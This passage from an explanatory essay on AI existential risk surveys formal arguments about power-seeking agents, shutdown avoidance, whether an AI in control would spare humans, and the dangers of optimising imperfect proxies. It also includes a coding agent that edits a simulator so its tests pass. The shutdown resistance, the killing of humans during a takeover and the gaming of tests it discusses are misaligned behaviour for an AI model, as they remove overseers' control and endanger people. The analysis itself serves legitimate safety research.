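This is less than one part in ten trillion. Human bodies would also provide little energy. At 10 million joules per kilogram, burning all of them would release 4 × 10¹⁸ joules, about as much energy as the Earth absorbs from the Sun in half a minute. All living things together store more. *The Biomass Distribution on Earth* (Yinon Bar-On, Rob Phillips and Ron Milo, 2018) estimates that they contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon. Dry plant matter is roughly half carbon and releases about 18 million joules per kilogram, so burning all this biomass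 would yield around 2 × 10²² joules, or two days of absorbed sunlight.

An agent would gain much more from the land, the continuing supply of energy, and the freedom to release heat. Machines turn nearly all the energy they use into heat, which the Earth can lose only by radiating it into space. According to NASA, sunlight at the Earth's distance carries 1,361 watts per square metre, and the Earth reflects about 29 percent of it. The Earth absorbs an average of about 240 watts per square metre of its surface, which has four times the area of the disc that catches the light. This totals about 122,000 terawatts, while humanity uses about 20.

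By the Stefan–Boltzmann law, the heat that a body radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature. The Earth radiates to space as if its temperature were about 255 K. If machines add a fraction *f* to the heat from absorbed sunlight, the temperature must rise until the planet radiates that much more:

Δ*T* = 255 × [(1 + *f*)^¼ − 1].

| Added heat, as a share of absorbed sunlight | Power | Multiple of current human energy use | Warming before feedbacks |
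|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,220 TW | about 60 | 0.6 K |
| 10% | 12,200 TW | about 600 | 6 K |
| 100% | 122,000 TW | about 6,000 | 48 K |

Feedbacks such as extra water vapour would probably make the warming worse. A rise of six degrees, roughly how much the world has warmed since the coldest part of the last ice age, would ruin much of the world's farming, though some people would probably survive. A rise of 48 degrees would take the average surface temperature from about 15°C to 63°C, which is too hot for crops but tolerable for many electronic components.

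How soon an agent could reach these levels would depend on how fast its industry grew. If energy use grew by 2 percent a year, it would take more than three centuries to reach the 10 percent level. If it doubled every year, it would reach that level in a little over nine years and the 100 percent level about three years later.

The calculation applies to energy from nuclear reactors or beamed down from space. Solar panels that catch light the ground would have absorbed add no heat, though they compete with crops for light and land. An agent could also avoid the problem by moving its industry into space. The danger from heat is therefore greatest if the agent expands quickly, builds on Earth because the factories are already there, and doesn't value what the heat would destroy.

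### The analogy with extinct species

Humans have already caused extinctions in similar ways, mostly without ill will. The baiji, a dolphin of the Yangtze, died out after decades of fishing, shipping and dam-building, and a survey in 2006 found none. Hunters wiped out Steller's sea cow for its meat and fat within thirty years of its scientific discovery in 1741. Tasmania's government treated the thylacine, a marsupial predator, as a threat and paid a bounty for each one killed, because farmers blamed it for sheep losses.

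These cases support one part of the argument well, which is that even a harmless species like the baiji can disappear because a more capable one wants its habitat.

The analogy is less reliable as a prediction about AI. Many extinctions happened because thousands of people each did a little damage without anyone choosing the total, or because nobody realised how few animals were left. A single agent with an accurate world model would know what it was doing, so it would destroy humanity only if its goal allowed it to. Humans also now spend money to keep condors and pandas alive. And people train AI systems and can try to make them care about humans, whereas the baiji had no part in shaping human goals.

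In other respects an AI might be more dangerous to humans than humans have been to other animals. People need breathable air, food and mild temperatures, so they have a selfish reason to stop damaging the planet before it becomes uninhabitable. Machines don't need most of these things. Humans might also build a second AI that competes with the first, which could give the first a reason to eliminate them. People never had that reason to eliminate dolphins, because dolphins couldn't build a competitor to humanity.

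### Would an agent in control spare humans?

People's efforts to save pandas suggest that even slight concern can protect a weaker species when protecting it takes few resources. For an agent with access to the whole solar system, protecting humans would take a tiny share of what is available. The Earth intercepts about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output. Keeping eight billion people alive in closed habitats, at 10 kilowatts each, would take even less, about one part in five trillion.

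In *But Why Would the AI Kill Us?*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2023) argues that a truly indifferent agent would not spare the Earth just because it would lose little by doing so. Such an agent would not compare the Earth's resources with those of the rest of the universe. It would take them as long as they yielded more than it used up in collecting them. It could also kill people without touching them, since enclosing the Sun to collect its energy would freeze the Earth. Yudkowsky (2024) uses money to make the same point in *The Sun Is Big, but Superintelligences Will Not Spare Earth a Little Sunlight*. Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, had about $170 billion, and about $77 is the same fraction of that fortune as the Earth's sunlight is of the Sun's output. Arnault would hardly notice losing $77, but he does not give that amount to everyone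 who asks.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano disputed the assumption of complete indifference in a reply to Soares. He argued that humanity would readily spend a trillionth of its resources, about $100 a year, on minor concerns, including the environment and people it mostly doesn't care about. An AI with complicated goals may have minor concerns too, and human survival could be one of them. Arnault's own behaviour is mixed evidence, since his family pledged €200 million to rebuild Notre-Dame. In *Notes on Fatalities from AI Takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research separates deaths during a takeover from deaths caused by the industrial expansion that follows. He thinks quite small motives to spare humans could prevent many of the deaths from expansion.

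Even an agent indifferent to humans could have instrumental reasons to spare them, so indifference alone would not make Soares and Yudkowsky right. Bostrom notes that a superintelligence might suspect it is living in a simulation run by another superintelligence, and might act on its guesses about what kind of simulation that is. If it thought someone was testing how it treats weaker beings, sparing humans could be a sensible precaution. Nobody knows how much weight such an agent would give to that possibility.

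The two sides disagree less than they appear to, because what the agent gives up by sparing people changes over time. Let *w* be the value the agent gives to human survival and *c* the value it gives up by sparing people, both as fractions of everything it could achieve with all the resources within its reach. The agent spares people if *w* is greater than *c*. Once it controls the solar system, leaving the Earth its sunlight makes *c* about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, so a *w* of one in a billion is enough.

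While the agent is still fighting for control, *c* may be much larger. Suppose killing everyone would raise its chance of winning by one percentage point. Sparing people would then mean giving up a hundredth of everything it hopes to gain, so its concern for them would have to be about 22 million times stronger than it would need to be after winning. An agent that would keep humans alive once it had won might therefore kill them before it wins.

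For humans to survive, then, the agent must have some concern for them, or some reason to act as if it did, and mass killing must not be useful to it while it is securing control. The concern must be for living people, because an agent that valued human minds in the abstract might prefer to keep recordings of them, which would take less room. Christiano and Greenblatt have the better case that humans would survive if the agent already had secure control and cared even slightly about living people, but they do not claim that it would give control back.

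## Theorems on whether agents seek power

The chess robot and the pi-computing machine show that particular goals can give an agent reasons to survive and take resources, but a few examples can't establish that most goals do. Since the mid-2010s, several researchers have tried to prove the general claim. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved that in many environments, most goals make it best for an agent to keep its options open and avoid shutdown. Most of the later proofs build on this one.

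### Power as a choice of outcomes

Turner and colleagues use a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from numerical rewards. As in the theorem on world models, the environment has finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities. The agent's goal is a reward function, which assigns a number to every state. The agent tries to maximise its total reward over time, and a discount rate γ sets how much later rewards count. At γ = 0.9, each step of delay reduces a reward's weight by a tenth, while at γ = 1 delay doesn't reduce it at all.

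They define the power of a state *s* as

Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

*R*(*s*) is the reward for being in state *s*, *V*(*s*) is the largest total reward the agent can expect starting from *s*, and E is the average over the reward functions it might have. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent can't change where it already is. The factor in front turns the total into a reward per step, which stays finite as γ approaches 1.

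Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down stays in one state forever, so its average reward is 1/2 per step. An agent that can choose the better of two states and stay there gets the larger of two random numbers, which averages 2/3. With three states to choose from, the average is 3/4.

Some policy would pick the winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to say that you have the power to win the lottery. Turner and colleagues therefore also define power by the best policy that the agent knows. In their example, one road leads to two outcomes and another leads to three, but the agent can reach two of those three only by finding, for each, one particular action among an astronomical number of others. An agent that hasn't found these actions has more power on the road with two outcomes. Once it has a complete world model, it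 has more power on the road with three. An observer therefore needs to know what an agent knows to tell whether it is seeking power.

### Why most reward functions favour staying on

In the simplest case, an agent can let its operators shut it down, which leads to one permanent outcome, or stay on and choose among *k* other permanent outcomes. Draw a reward for each outcome independently from the same continuous distribution. Each of the *k* + 1 outcomes is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the agent does best by staying on with probability

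*k* / (*k* + 1).

This is 75 percent for *k* = 3 and 99 percent for *k* = 99.

The proof by Turner and colleagues doesn't require rewards to be drawn independently. It starts from any reward function and considers every way of reassigning the same rewards to different states. If four outcomes, one of them shutdown, have rewards of 8, 5, 2 and 0, there are 24 ways to assign them. Shutdown gets the 8 in six of these, and the agent does best by staying on in the other 18. In larger environments, the proof pairs each reward function that makes shutdown best with one that makes staying on best, by exchanging shutdown's reward with that of another permanent outcome. No two reward functions get the same partner, so at least as many favour staying on as favour shutdown.

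"Most" therefore means at least half of the reassignments. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Alexander Turner and Prasad Tadepalli strengthened this guarantee by counting several exchanges for each reward function. In a small environment with shutdown and three other permanent outcomes, the guarantee rises from one half to three quarters, which matches the simple case with *k* = 3. They suggest that dying immediately is best for Pac-Man under perhaps only one reward function in a million.

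The shutdown result applies to agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. An agent that looks only one step ahead has no tendency to avoid shutdown, because the state after shutdown is as likely as any other single state to have the highest reward. Turner and colleagues also have a version for every discount rate, but it requires the possibilities after one action to contain an exact, relabelled copy of the possibilities after the other. They acknowledge that few environments satisfy this.

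The best action sometimes leads to less power, so the result is not true by definition. In another example, an agent can go to a state from which it can reach three outcomes, or to a state that offers only two of them. With random rewards, the first state has a power of 3/4 and the second has 2/3. But an agent that prefers one of the two shared outcomes reaches it sooner through the second state, so two thirds of agents with random rewards choose the state with less power.

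Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, but they prove nothing about resources or people. They say they don't yet understand formally when seeking power takes power away from others.

### A model with resources

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, 2016) models resources directly. It divides the world into regions, each with its own state. At every step the agent distributes its resources among the regions. Its actions change the regions, use up some resources and may release others, which it can later spend in other regions. Its utility is the sum of the values it gives to the regions. Humans live in one region, and the agent gives that region the same value whatever happens there.

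Suppose that stripping the humans' region would use 2 units of energy and release 10, and that every unit spent elsewhere adds one point to the agent's utility. If the agent places no value on the intact region, stripping it gains 8 points, so the agent strips it. The agent would leave the region alone if stripping it used 12 units, or if the agent valued the intact region at more than 8 points. Soares later applied the same comparison of gain and effort to the whole Earth.

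This result supports the resource claim more directly than a theorem about shutdown does, and it makes precise why indifference can be dangerous. But it holds only if the agent is completely indifferent to what happens in the region and more resources keep helping it elsewhere. The model also treats the humans as just part of the region's state. They can't offer a trade or threaten revenge, and whoever sets up the model can represent such responses only by making the region take more resources to strip.

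### Goals that survive training

Training rules out many of the goals an agent could have. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) therefore consider only the reward functions under which the trained agent's behaviour in the training states is optimal. In the video game CoinRun, an agent trained only on levels with a coin at the far end might have learned to seek either the coin or the end of the level, since both goals fit its training. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

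Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in an unfamiliar situation, where it can shut down or carry on. The rewards of states it never visited had no influence on its training, so swapping them produces another goal that fits the training equally well. Take a goal that favours shutdown, and swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent can keep returning to. The agent can collect the reward for shutting down only once, but it can collect the same reward many times in the other state, so the new goal favours carrying on. If there are *n* such states, at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals that fit the training lead the agent to avoid shutdown.

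More patience makes *n* larger. At γ = 0.9, a state that the agent can reach in 20 steps and then stay in counts towards *n*. A state that takes 25 steps to reach doesn't, because all the rewards from staying there, once discounted, add up to less than one reward of the same size on the first step.

This brings the theory closer to real systems, but the theorem relies on strong assumptions, which Krakovna and Kramar list. The agent must have learned a goal, and training must have picked it uniformly at random from all the goals compatible with that training. No reward can be negative, which excludes an agent that would shut down to escape something it dislikes. The agent also can't get from the new situation to any state it visited in training. Shutdown has to be new to the agent, so the theorem doesn't cover agents trained to accept it. The uniform choice seems the least realistic assumption,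 since an agent that has learned to value something in familiar situations will probably value similar things in unfamiliar ones.

### Why random desires give Gallow weaker results

Gallow also draws an agent's desires at random but finds only weak biases, partly because he describes outcomes differently. Turner and colleagues, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares, allow different actions to lead to the same outcome. Gallow argues that real outcomes include how they came about, so a world in which the agent calculates pi without interruption differs from one in which it first stops to use humanity's atoms. An agent could care about that difference and might not want to interrupt its calculations.

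The agent tends to favour predictable actions because each distinct outcome has its own random desirability. The value of an unpredictable action is an average of many such random numbers, so it is less likely to be the highest available. The bias is modest. In one illustration with three actions, the agent has a 38 percent chance of choosing the most predictable, against 33 and 29 percent for the others. The agent may even favour being shut down, because the future could be harder to predict with a novel and disruptive agent in it.

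Gallow also proves that in a one-off choice among *n* actions, each has at least a 1/2^(*n*−1) chance of being chosen. If one of three actions is to shut down, a random agent shuts down at least a quarter of the time. This is compatible with the 99 percent figure, because with 100 actions the minimum is practically zero. Gallow accepts a bias towards actions that leave more choices for later, which would also favour staying on in Turner's model, but he doesn't count it as a bias towards power in the ordinary sense. Whether an action leaves more choices depends on the decision, and having more choices can be a nuisance, since they take longer to deliberate over and may provoke resentment.

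### What would help, what agents pursue, and how far they go

Even a strong tendency to seek power would not be enough for the argument about human extinction. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, takes Gallow's distinction between what would be useful and what is worth pursuing one step further, with three claims:

- **Goal Realization:** some things, such as power, would help with a wide range of final goals.
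- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would be permanently and catastrophically disempowered.

Money would help Thorstad with many of his aims, and he likes receiving his salary every month. But he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Very few people want to rule the world, partly, he thinks, because the prospect doesn't appeal to them. The argument for existential catastrophe needs Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, and Thorstad makes three objections to the claim that Turner's model supports it.

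Thorstad's first objection is that avoiding shutdown is different from disempowering humanity. Resistance to shutdown explains why people can't easily stop an agent that is already pursuing a catastrophic goal, but it doesn't show that an agent will pursue such a goal. Power in Turner's sense is only a good position from which to reach one's goals, and an agent might want it in order to save the whales. Turner and colleagues offer only their conjecture about resources to link avoiding shutdown to disempowering humanity. Thorstad is right about this, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares establish the link only for an agent that is completely indifferent to people.

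His next objection is that designers could remove the threat by adding states. Suppose they replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent might count sheep, and which it can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland has 997 states and the rest of the world offers three permanent outcomes, the counting argument gives a 99.7 percent chance that the agent's favourite outcome is in Dreamland. A defender of the theorem who accepts this must also accept that agents are easy to make harmless. The defender could reply that a sensible agent would regard all the Dreamland states as much the same, but then we can no longer predict what the agent will do from the number of states, which was the reason for expecting it to avoid shutdown.

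The reply that the states are much the same seems correct, since people build agents to affect the world, and counting sheep in a thousand ways doesn't advance a goal about paperclips or profits. But this reply is a claim about which goals agents are likely to have, and symmetry between states cannot establish it.

Thorstad's last objection is that rearrangements of an agent's rewards matter only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them. An agent that ranks shutdown highest will shut down, even if most rearrangements of its values would have led it to resist. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but he doesn't think he came close to having those values, and adding blackmail and murder to the list of options wouldn't bring him any closer. He expects a superintelligent agent to learn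 values well enough that it wouldn't come close to having harmful ones either, partly because language models already show a good understanding of morality.

Krakovna and Kramar partly answer this, because they rearrange only the rewards that training left open. Their answer still depends on training picking among the remaining goals at random. The theorems assume an answer to whether a system could easily have ended up with worse values, which depends on how training works.

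### Tarsney's partial defence

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tries to preserve what is right in the claim that agents seek power, using weaker assumptions. Earlier theorems assume that an agent adds up discounted rewards, or that its world has a particular structure. Tarsney's framework covers any finite decision tree, in which choices and chance events lead to final outcomes, and any agent that maximises expected utility.

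He defines a random agent by three conditions on how it gets its utility function. Swapping the utilities of any outcomes must not change the probability, no range of utilities can have zero probability, and the agent must almost certainly care about something. Unlike Gallow, he doesn't assume that the utilities of different outcomes are independent.

Each plan open to an agent gives it a lottery, meaning a probability for each final outcome. An agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries. Tarsney defines "wider" precisely in four ways and proves results about how a random agent chooses between a more powerful option A and a less powerful option B.

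| How A gives more power than B | What a random agent does |
|---|---|
| A offers every lottery that B offers, and some others | Is more likely to choose A |
| A extends B's range of lotteries in every direction | Almost certainly chooses A |
| A offers every lottery that B offers, and some others, once one relabels the outcomes | Is at least as likely to choose A |
| A extends B's range in every direction, once one relabels the outcomes | Is more likely to choose A |

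Survival fits this scheme fairly well. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, and if it could have got the same lottery by surviving and doing nothing, surviving leaves it with that option and others. Free information fits too, because an agent can always ignore what it learns. Tarsney is less sure about resources, since it takes some idealisation to suppose that money or computing power helps with every possible end. He also admits that most real choices close off some possibilities while opening others, so few meet the strictest conditions.

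A single scale of power that ranked every pair of options would be more useful, but Tarsney proves that no such scale can predict random agents' choices. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes, and a veto lets the agent rule out one, leaving the other nine equally likely. A boost lets it raise one outcome's probability to 25 percent, leaving the others at about 8 percent each. The expected utility of each option depends on how easily the agent is satisfied.

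| Agent | Veto | Boost |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: nine outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, nine worth 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

The easy-to-please agent takes the veto and the hard-to-please agent takes the boost. Tarsney's three conditions allow nearly all random agents to be easy to please, or nearly all to be hard to please, so without knowing more about an agent, we can't predict which option it will choose or say which gives more power.

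This difficulty shrinks when an agent could gain absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Either agent would then get its favourite outcome, so no other position could be better for it. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, because small changes in the available lotteries make only small changes in expected utility.

How much an agent would risk for power depends on how satisfied it would be without trying for it. Let its favourite outcome be worth 1, a failed attempt 0, and life without an attempt *v*. The agent tries only if its chance of success is greater than *v*. A hard-to-please agent with *v* = 0.01 will try with a 2 percent chance of success, while an easy-to-please agent with *v* = 0.9 will decline even at 85 percent. Tarsney therefore thinks the theorems may predict little in a world like the present one, where nobody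 can expect absolute power and pursuing power is risky. They would predict more about an agent with superhuman abilities and a good chance of taking control.

Tarsney doesn't claim that an agent must take power from people to have it. If friends are ordering a pizza and each would give way to any of the others, they all have absolute power over the toppings. Agents have reason to fight over power when they want different things and won't give way, as the argument about misaligned AI assumes. Tarsney also leaves open that an agent might dislike power-seeking in itself.

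### From sets of goals to a particular system

These theorems describe tendencies across a set of goals that the researcher has chosen. Within that set, they show that relatively few goals lead an agent to accept shutdown, and that an agent is more likely to resist when it plans far ahead, can reach many outcomes, is in a situation unlike its training, or has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. Someone testing real systems can use these conditions to decide which situations to try.

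We can't learn a particular trained system's goals from these theorems. After the 2021 conference that accepted *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, Turner and colleagues added a warning that the best possible policies may behave quite differently from the ones that real systems learn. They also say in a footnote that a reward function describes a trained agent's goals in some cases, such as chess with a reward only for winning, but not in others. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a preprint that relies on several of these theorems, still treats as an open question whether the most advanced trained systems represent shutdown as a disadvantage.

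Suppose training makes an agent accept shutdown nine times in ten and otherwise leaves it with a random goal, in a world where staying on allows 99 outcomes and shutdown allows one. The probability that the agent resists shutdown is 0.1 × 0.99, or 9.9 percent. If staying on allowed only three outcomes, the probability would be 7.5 percent. The training's success rate matters far more than the number of outcomes, and researchers can find that rate only by studying trained systems.

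## Theorems on strong optimisation of an imperfect goal

The theorems about power cover a very wide range of goals. Designers choose goals with some care, so it also matters how much harm an agent would do with a goal that is nearly right. That harm depends on how strongly the agent optimises, as a small example shows.

Suppose ten outcomes are possible. Humans value nine of them at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, and the agent's goal scores all nine correctly. The tenth is worth 0 to humans, but the goal scores it 1. An agent with no influence leaves all ten equally likely. A stronger agent moves probability towards the high scores, by giving each outcome a weight of

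exp(*k* × score)

and dividing by the sum of the weights. Here *k* is the optimisation strength. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, call an agent of this kind a Boltzmann optimiser.

| Strength *k* | Chance of the tenth outcome | Average score | Average human value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 21% | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 34% | 0.82 | 0.48 |
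| 10 | 63% | 0.94 | 0.31 |
| 20 | 86% | 0.98 | 0.12 |

Human value rises to a peak at about *k* = 2.4, drops below its starting level soon after *k* = 5, and then tends to 0. A weak agent helps because high scores usually go with high human value (the correlation across the ten outcomes is 0.45). A very strong agent puts almost all the probability on the outcome with the top score, so the result depends almost entirely on whether that score is right.

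The score in this example is a proxy objective, or proxy, meaning an imperfect stand-in for human preferences that an AI system is trained or told to pursue. In the 1970s the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once a government relies on them for control. People now usually state Goodhart's law more generally, as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The instance of the law that matters here is over-optimisation, which means pushing a proxy so hard that what it stood for gets worse. In the example, over-optimisation begins at the peak.

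By design, the goal's one mistake in this example is in the worst possible place. A theorem applies to AI only if it shows why real mistakes would end up there.

### What the goal leaves out

One explanation is scarcity. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world as a list of attributes, such as health or wealth, and assumes that people always want more of each. Resources are limited, so past some point, increasing one attribute means reducing another. Each attribute has a minimum level. A designer gives the agent a goal that leaves out at least one attribute, and the agent keeps changing the world to raise its score on that goal.

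They prove that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its lowest level. Suppose one were still above that level. The agent could lower it slightly without affecting its score, then raise the score by spending the freed resources on something its goal does count. The state would therefore not have been final.

In their main example, a company ranks posts for its users. It cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and overall value is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention, so the squares of the four can total at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement is harder and well-being is extremely hard, so the company tells the agent to maximise revenue plus engagement. The table shows one possible path from an illustrative starting point, with 0 as the lowest level of each attribute.

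| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Agent's score | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| 3.7 | 6 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The agent first uses spare attention, which harms nobody. It then trades diversity and well-being for revenue and engagement. This benefits people overall until all four quantities reach 5, after which the agent destroys more value than it creates. The last step raises the score by 0.14 but lowers overall value by 1.9.

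Losing all diversity and well-being leaves this company worse off than when it started, but not ruined. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that driving omitted attributes to their minimum may not even be suboptimal. They therefore prove in a second theorem that overall value falls below any given level if the omitted attribute can sink low enough and nothing else can make up for the loss. More exactly, for any level of value, the set of possible worlds at least that good must be closed and bounded, so that no attribute can rise or fall without limit while people stay equally well off.

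The condition fails if giving up one unit of well-being always yields exactly one unit of revenue and people value both equally, because the agent can then convert one into the other forever without changing the total. The condition holds more easily when returns diminish, as in the table, where each extra unit of revenue uses up more attention than the last.

In the argument about extinction, the omitted attribute would be human survival, and at its lowest level nobody is left alive. The model supports the same warning as Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, in which an indifferent agent strips the humans' region for energy, and it covers a much wider range of goals. However, it applies only if human survival uses up something the agent could use for its goal. Humans need land, sunlight and a cool atmosphere, all of which an agent that industrialises the whole planet could use up, but an agent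 that only runs software on a few servers would gain little by taking them.

### Goals that count everything crudely

Developers who train AI systems on human writing and human feedback are unlikely to leave survival out of the system's goal altogether. The goal would more probably reflect everything people care about, but in somewhat wrong proportions. Cross and colleagues report that Neth raised this point in a 2026 review of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result. Neth found the work insightful but objected that it considers only proxies that omit something, even though a proxy can respond to every attribute and still be simpler than what people want.

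Cross and colleagues took up the suggestion by studying agents that want more of every attribute that people want more of, but trade the attributes off at different rates. Such an agent always ends up in an efficient state, where no attribute can rise unless another falls. Some efficient states may still be terrible for people. Cross and colleagues prove that, provided the attributes can't grow without limit, for every efficient state, however little people value it, there is a proxy of this kind that leads a strong agent there. In their example, a restaurant's agent cares about both the number of meals and the customers' satisfaction, but may still give up satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

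The damage depends on how far the agent's weights are from the owner's. Suppose the squares of meals and satisfaction can add up to at most 100, and the owner counts satisfaction twice as heavily as meals. The best possible result is worth 22.4 to the owner. An agent that instead counts meals twice as heavily as satisfaction achieves 17.9, which is 80 percent of the best. An agent that counts meals a hundred times as heavily achieves 10.2, less than half. Neither agent ends up with no meals and no satisfaction, because both give some weight to each. Cross and colleagues prove that an agent of this kind can reach the worst possible state only if the range of possible states has an unusual shape, which they call "not terribly natural".

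Neth's criticism is therefore strong. A goal that mentions everything protects people from moderate errors in the weights, at least where the trade-offs are as smooth as in this restaurant, but not from extreme errors. If one efficient state has the most factories and no people, optimising some goal that values both factories and people leads to that state.

Cross and colleagues also consider goals that score whole outcomes rather than their attributes. If people regard no outcome as perfect, a goal with a single wrong score can be catastrophic, as in the ten-outcome example. If people regard some outcomes as perfect, a catastrophic goal has to be wrong about all of those and at least one more. In a world that varies continuously, a catastrophic goal always exists, however rarely and however slightly designers allow it to differ from people's values elsewhere. The proof adds a very narrow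 spike to the true values, which gives the top score to the outcome that people like least.

These theorems show that catastrophic proxies exist, but not that training is likely to produce one, as Cross and colleagues say themselves. They describe the goal with the spike as unnatural, and they expect the most natural goals that pass a strict test to suit people well. Estimating the probability of a catastrophic proxy would require knowing how likely training is to produce each possible goal. Machine learning seems to favour simple functions, but this alone doesn't determine the probability, because what counts as simple depends on the language used to describe the functions.

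The ten outcomes illustrate the difference. Suppose a goal scores all ten correctly, including the worthless one, and then one score, chosen at random, is replaced with a random number between 0 and 1. An unlimited agent chooses the worthless outcome only if the replaced score is that outcome's and the new score is above 0.9, which has a 1 percent chance of happening. On average the agent's choice is worth about 0.85, close to the best available 0.9.

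The odds get worse when the agent has more outcomes to choose from. Suppose there are a million, with values spread evenly between 0 and 0.9, and 1 percent of the scores are wrong in the same random way. About a thousand of the wrong scores are above 0.9, so the outcome with the top score is almost certainly one that was scored wrongly. That outcome is worth 0.45 on average, the same as one picked at random, so the correct scores haven't improved the choice. Real errors needn't be random like this, and a trained system that scores similar outcomes similarly would make fewer isolated mistakes. But if strong optimisation does lead to something like a random outcome, the danger depends on what random outcomes are like.

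### How much a designer would have to specify

Strongly optimising an imperfect goal may have much worse results than acting at random. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, imagine a humanoid robot with an untrained neural network controlling its joints. It falls over and lies there, useless but harmless. They then imagine a superintelligent robot that tries to maximise the output of another untrained network, which assigns a number to whatever the robot's cameras see. This robot would do everything in its power to produce the images with the highest numbers, and the world in those images would probably look nothing like ours. Both robots rely on an untrained network, but the second is dangerous because it is competent.

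They base their definition of catastrophe on this contrast. They score each outcome from −1 to 1 by how good it is for the designer. A high reference point is the best average score an agent could get by acting without any information about the world or what the designer wants. A low reference point is the best average score from giving a fully informed agent a goal unrelated to what the designer wants. They set a safety threshold between the two, and an agent's performance is catastrophic if it falls below that threshold.

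They apply this to a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. If the agent does nothing, people go on running the grid as before. If it makes random changes, reviewers will reject almost all of them. But suppose it competently minimises the number of outages while ensuring that the code passes simulated safety tests. Most outages happen because protective systems shut equipment down when a sensor reading gets too high. The agent therefore raises the limits and edits the simulator so that the tests still pass, which increases the risk of a disastrous blackout. Designers could forbid both tricks once they had thought of them, but it is difficult to think of all the other tricks the agent might use.

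Marklund and colleagues express this difficulty as a minimum amount of information. If a fully informed agent pursues a fixed goal and stays above the safety threshold, the goal must carry at least

*D* / *p*

bits of information about what the designer wants. In this formula *p* is attainability. For any particular outcome, one can ask how likely a capable agent would be to bring it about if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face, and *p* is the highest such probability for any outcome. *D* depends on the safety threshold *T* and a baseline term *b*, which is the low reference point plus half a standard deviation:

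*D* = *T* log₂(*T*/*b*) + (1 − *T*) log₂[(1 − *T*)/(1 − *b*)].

With a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline term of 0.01, *D* is 2.82 − 0.49, or about 2.3 bits.

*D* reflects how hard it is to pick out a safe outcome when most outcomes are bad. The designer has to specify the goal before the agent has learned about its environment, and so must supply alternatives in case the agent can't bring a particular outcome about. If each outcome has a one-in-a-billion chance of being attainable, the designer needs to list about a billion safe outcomes to include one that is attainable. Dividing 2.3 bits by one in a billion gives 2.3 billion bits.

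The 2.3 billion bits come to about 290 megabytes, less than many films. Developers often teach a system human preferences by asking people to choose between two answers, and each choice supplies at most one bit. At ten seconds each, 2.3 billion choices would take about 3,200 people a year of full-time work, which a large AI company could afford. The text that language models learn from is also thousands of times larger than 290 megabytes, and some of it is about what people want.

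Marklund and colleagues suggest much larger quantities. For the coding agent, one outcome is a complete record of future prompts, data and logs, which might take terabytes to specify. Specifying millions or billions of alternatives would be far beyond anyone's ability. But *D* depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long it takes to describe one, and it grows slowly as they become rarer. Lowering the baseline term from 0.01 to one in a million raises *D* only to about 9 bits. *D* reaches terabytes only if safe outcomes are almost unimaginably rare, as they would be if the possible outcomes included every string of gibberish that could fill the logs. Nobody has measured *D* or *p* for a real system, so we can't yet use the formula to tell whether anyone could specify a safe goal.

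The formula also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent. Knowing that people like one outcome would then not help predict whether they like another, even if the two differed only in a single line of a log file. This is plainly false of human preferences, since someone who learns that people want the hospital to have power on Monday can guess that they also want it to have power on Tuesday.

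Marklund and colleagues recognise this limitation and prove a second version, which sorts outcomes into groups of equally good outcomes. Different groups remain independent. The same formula holds, except that *p* is now the chance of bringing about any outcome in the most attainable group. They argue that this chance may be as tiny as before, because if one outcome in a group is out of reach, the similar ones probably are too.

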